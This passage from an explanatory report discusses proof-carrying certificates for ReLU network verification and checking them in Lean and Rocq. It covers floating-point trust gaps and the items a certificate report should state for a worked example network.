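*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible, because such programs are large and complex. The verifier can instead output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the worked network, the proof that m ≥ 0.5 can consist mainly of the dual multipliers for lower slopes of 1/2, which are 1/2 for each of the inequalities h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ z2. The checker only has to add up the weighted inequalities and confirm that z3 is never negative and z4 never positive, without repeating the search for the multipliers.

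*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores such multipliers as fractions and checks them in exact arithmetic. An arithmetic error in the checker can let a false proof through. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in proof checker is written in C++ and uses floating point.

TorchLean, the system of George and colleagues, represents a network in Lean as a graph of operations, and each claim is about that graph. Lean checks the proofs that the interval rules are sound. An external verifier can supply intervals, lower slopes and splits, and a checker in Lean repeats the calculation and compares the results. The aim is to prove that if the checker accepts, the claim holds for the graph.

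Users still have to trust that the graph matches the deployed network. Lean does not verify the conversion from other software or the code that runs on graphics cards. It also cannot prove facts about its built-in floating-point numbers, so TorchLean includes a separate bit-by-bit model of float32. George and colleagues prove that the model's basic operations round exact results correctly as long as no overflow or invalid value occurs. Users must also assume that their processor behaves like the model. The model is slow. One stage of a search for a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python software.

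TorchLean used the faster built-in numbers for the 30 claims about digits described earlier, so the six certificates that its linear bounds produced depend on arithmetic that Lean has not verified. The 13 certificates from the external program would count as checked only after Lean had replayed them. Murray's work has a similar gap. Its proofs are in Rocq, another proof assistant, but separate, unverified Python code issues the certificates.

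### What a certificate report should state

Jia and Rinard call for a statement of what a verifier requires of the code that runs the network. A reader also needs enough information to reproduce the calculation and to see which network, inputs and arithmetic it covers.

| Item | What to state | Worked network |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Exact weights, preprocessing and export format | The listed weights and biases, no preprocessing |
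| Region | Centre, distance measure and radius, in the original input's units | x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] |
| Claim | The inequality to prove, and the verdict | Score A exceeds score B: "holds" |
| Method | Program version, source of the intervals, choice of lines, any splits, any use of sampling | IBP intervals, lower slopes of 1/2, no splits, lower bound 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | Format and rounding in the verifier; formats and orders of summation covered in the deployed network | Exact fractions, network in real arithmetic |

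For results on a whole test set, the report should also give the time limit and the number of "unknown" verdicts.

The worked network's certificate also holds in float32, because the rounding error is far smaller than the certified margin of 0.5. On the square, no number in the calculation exceeds 10, and there are about ten additions and subtractions, so the total rounding error is below 0.00001 in any order of summation.
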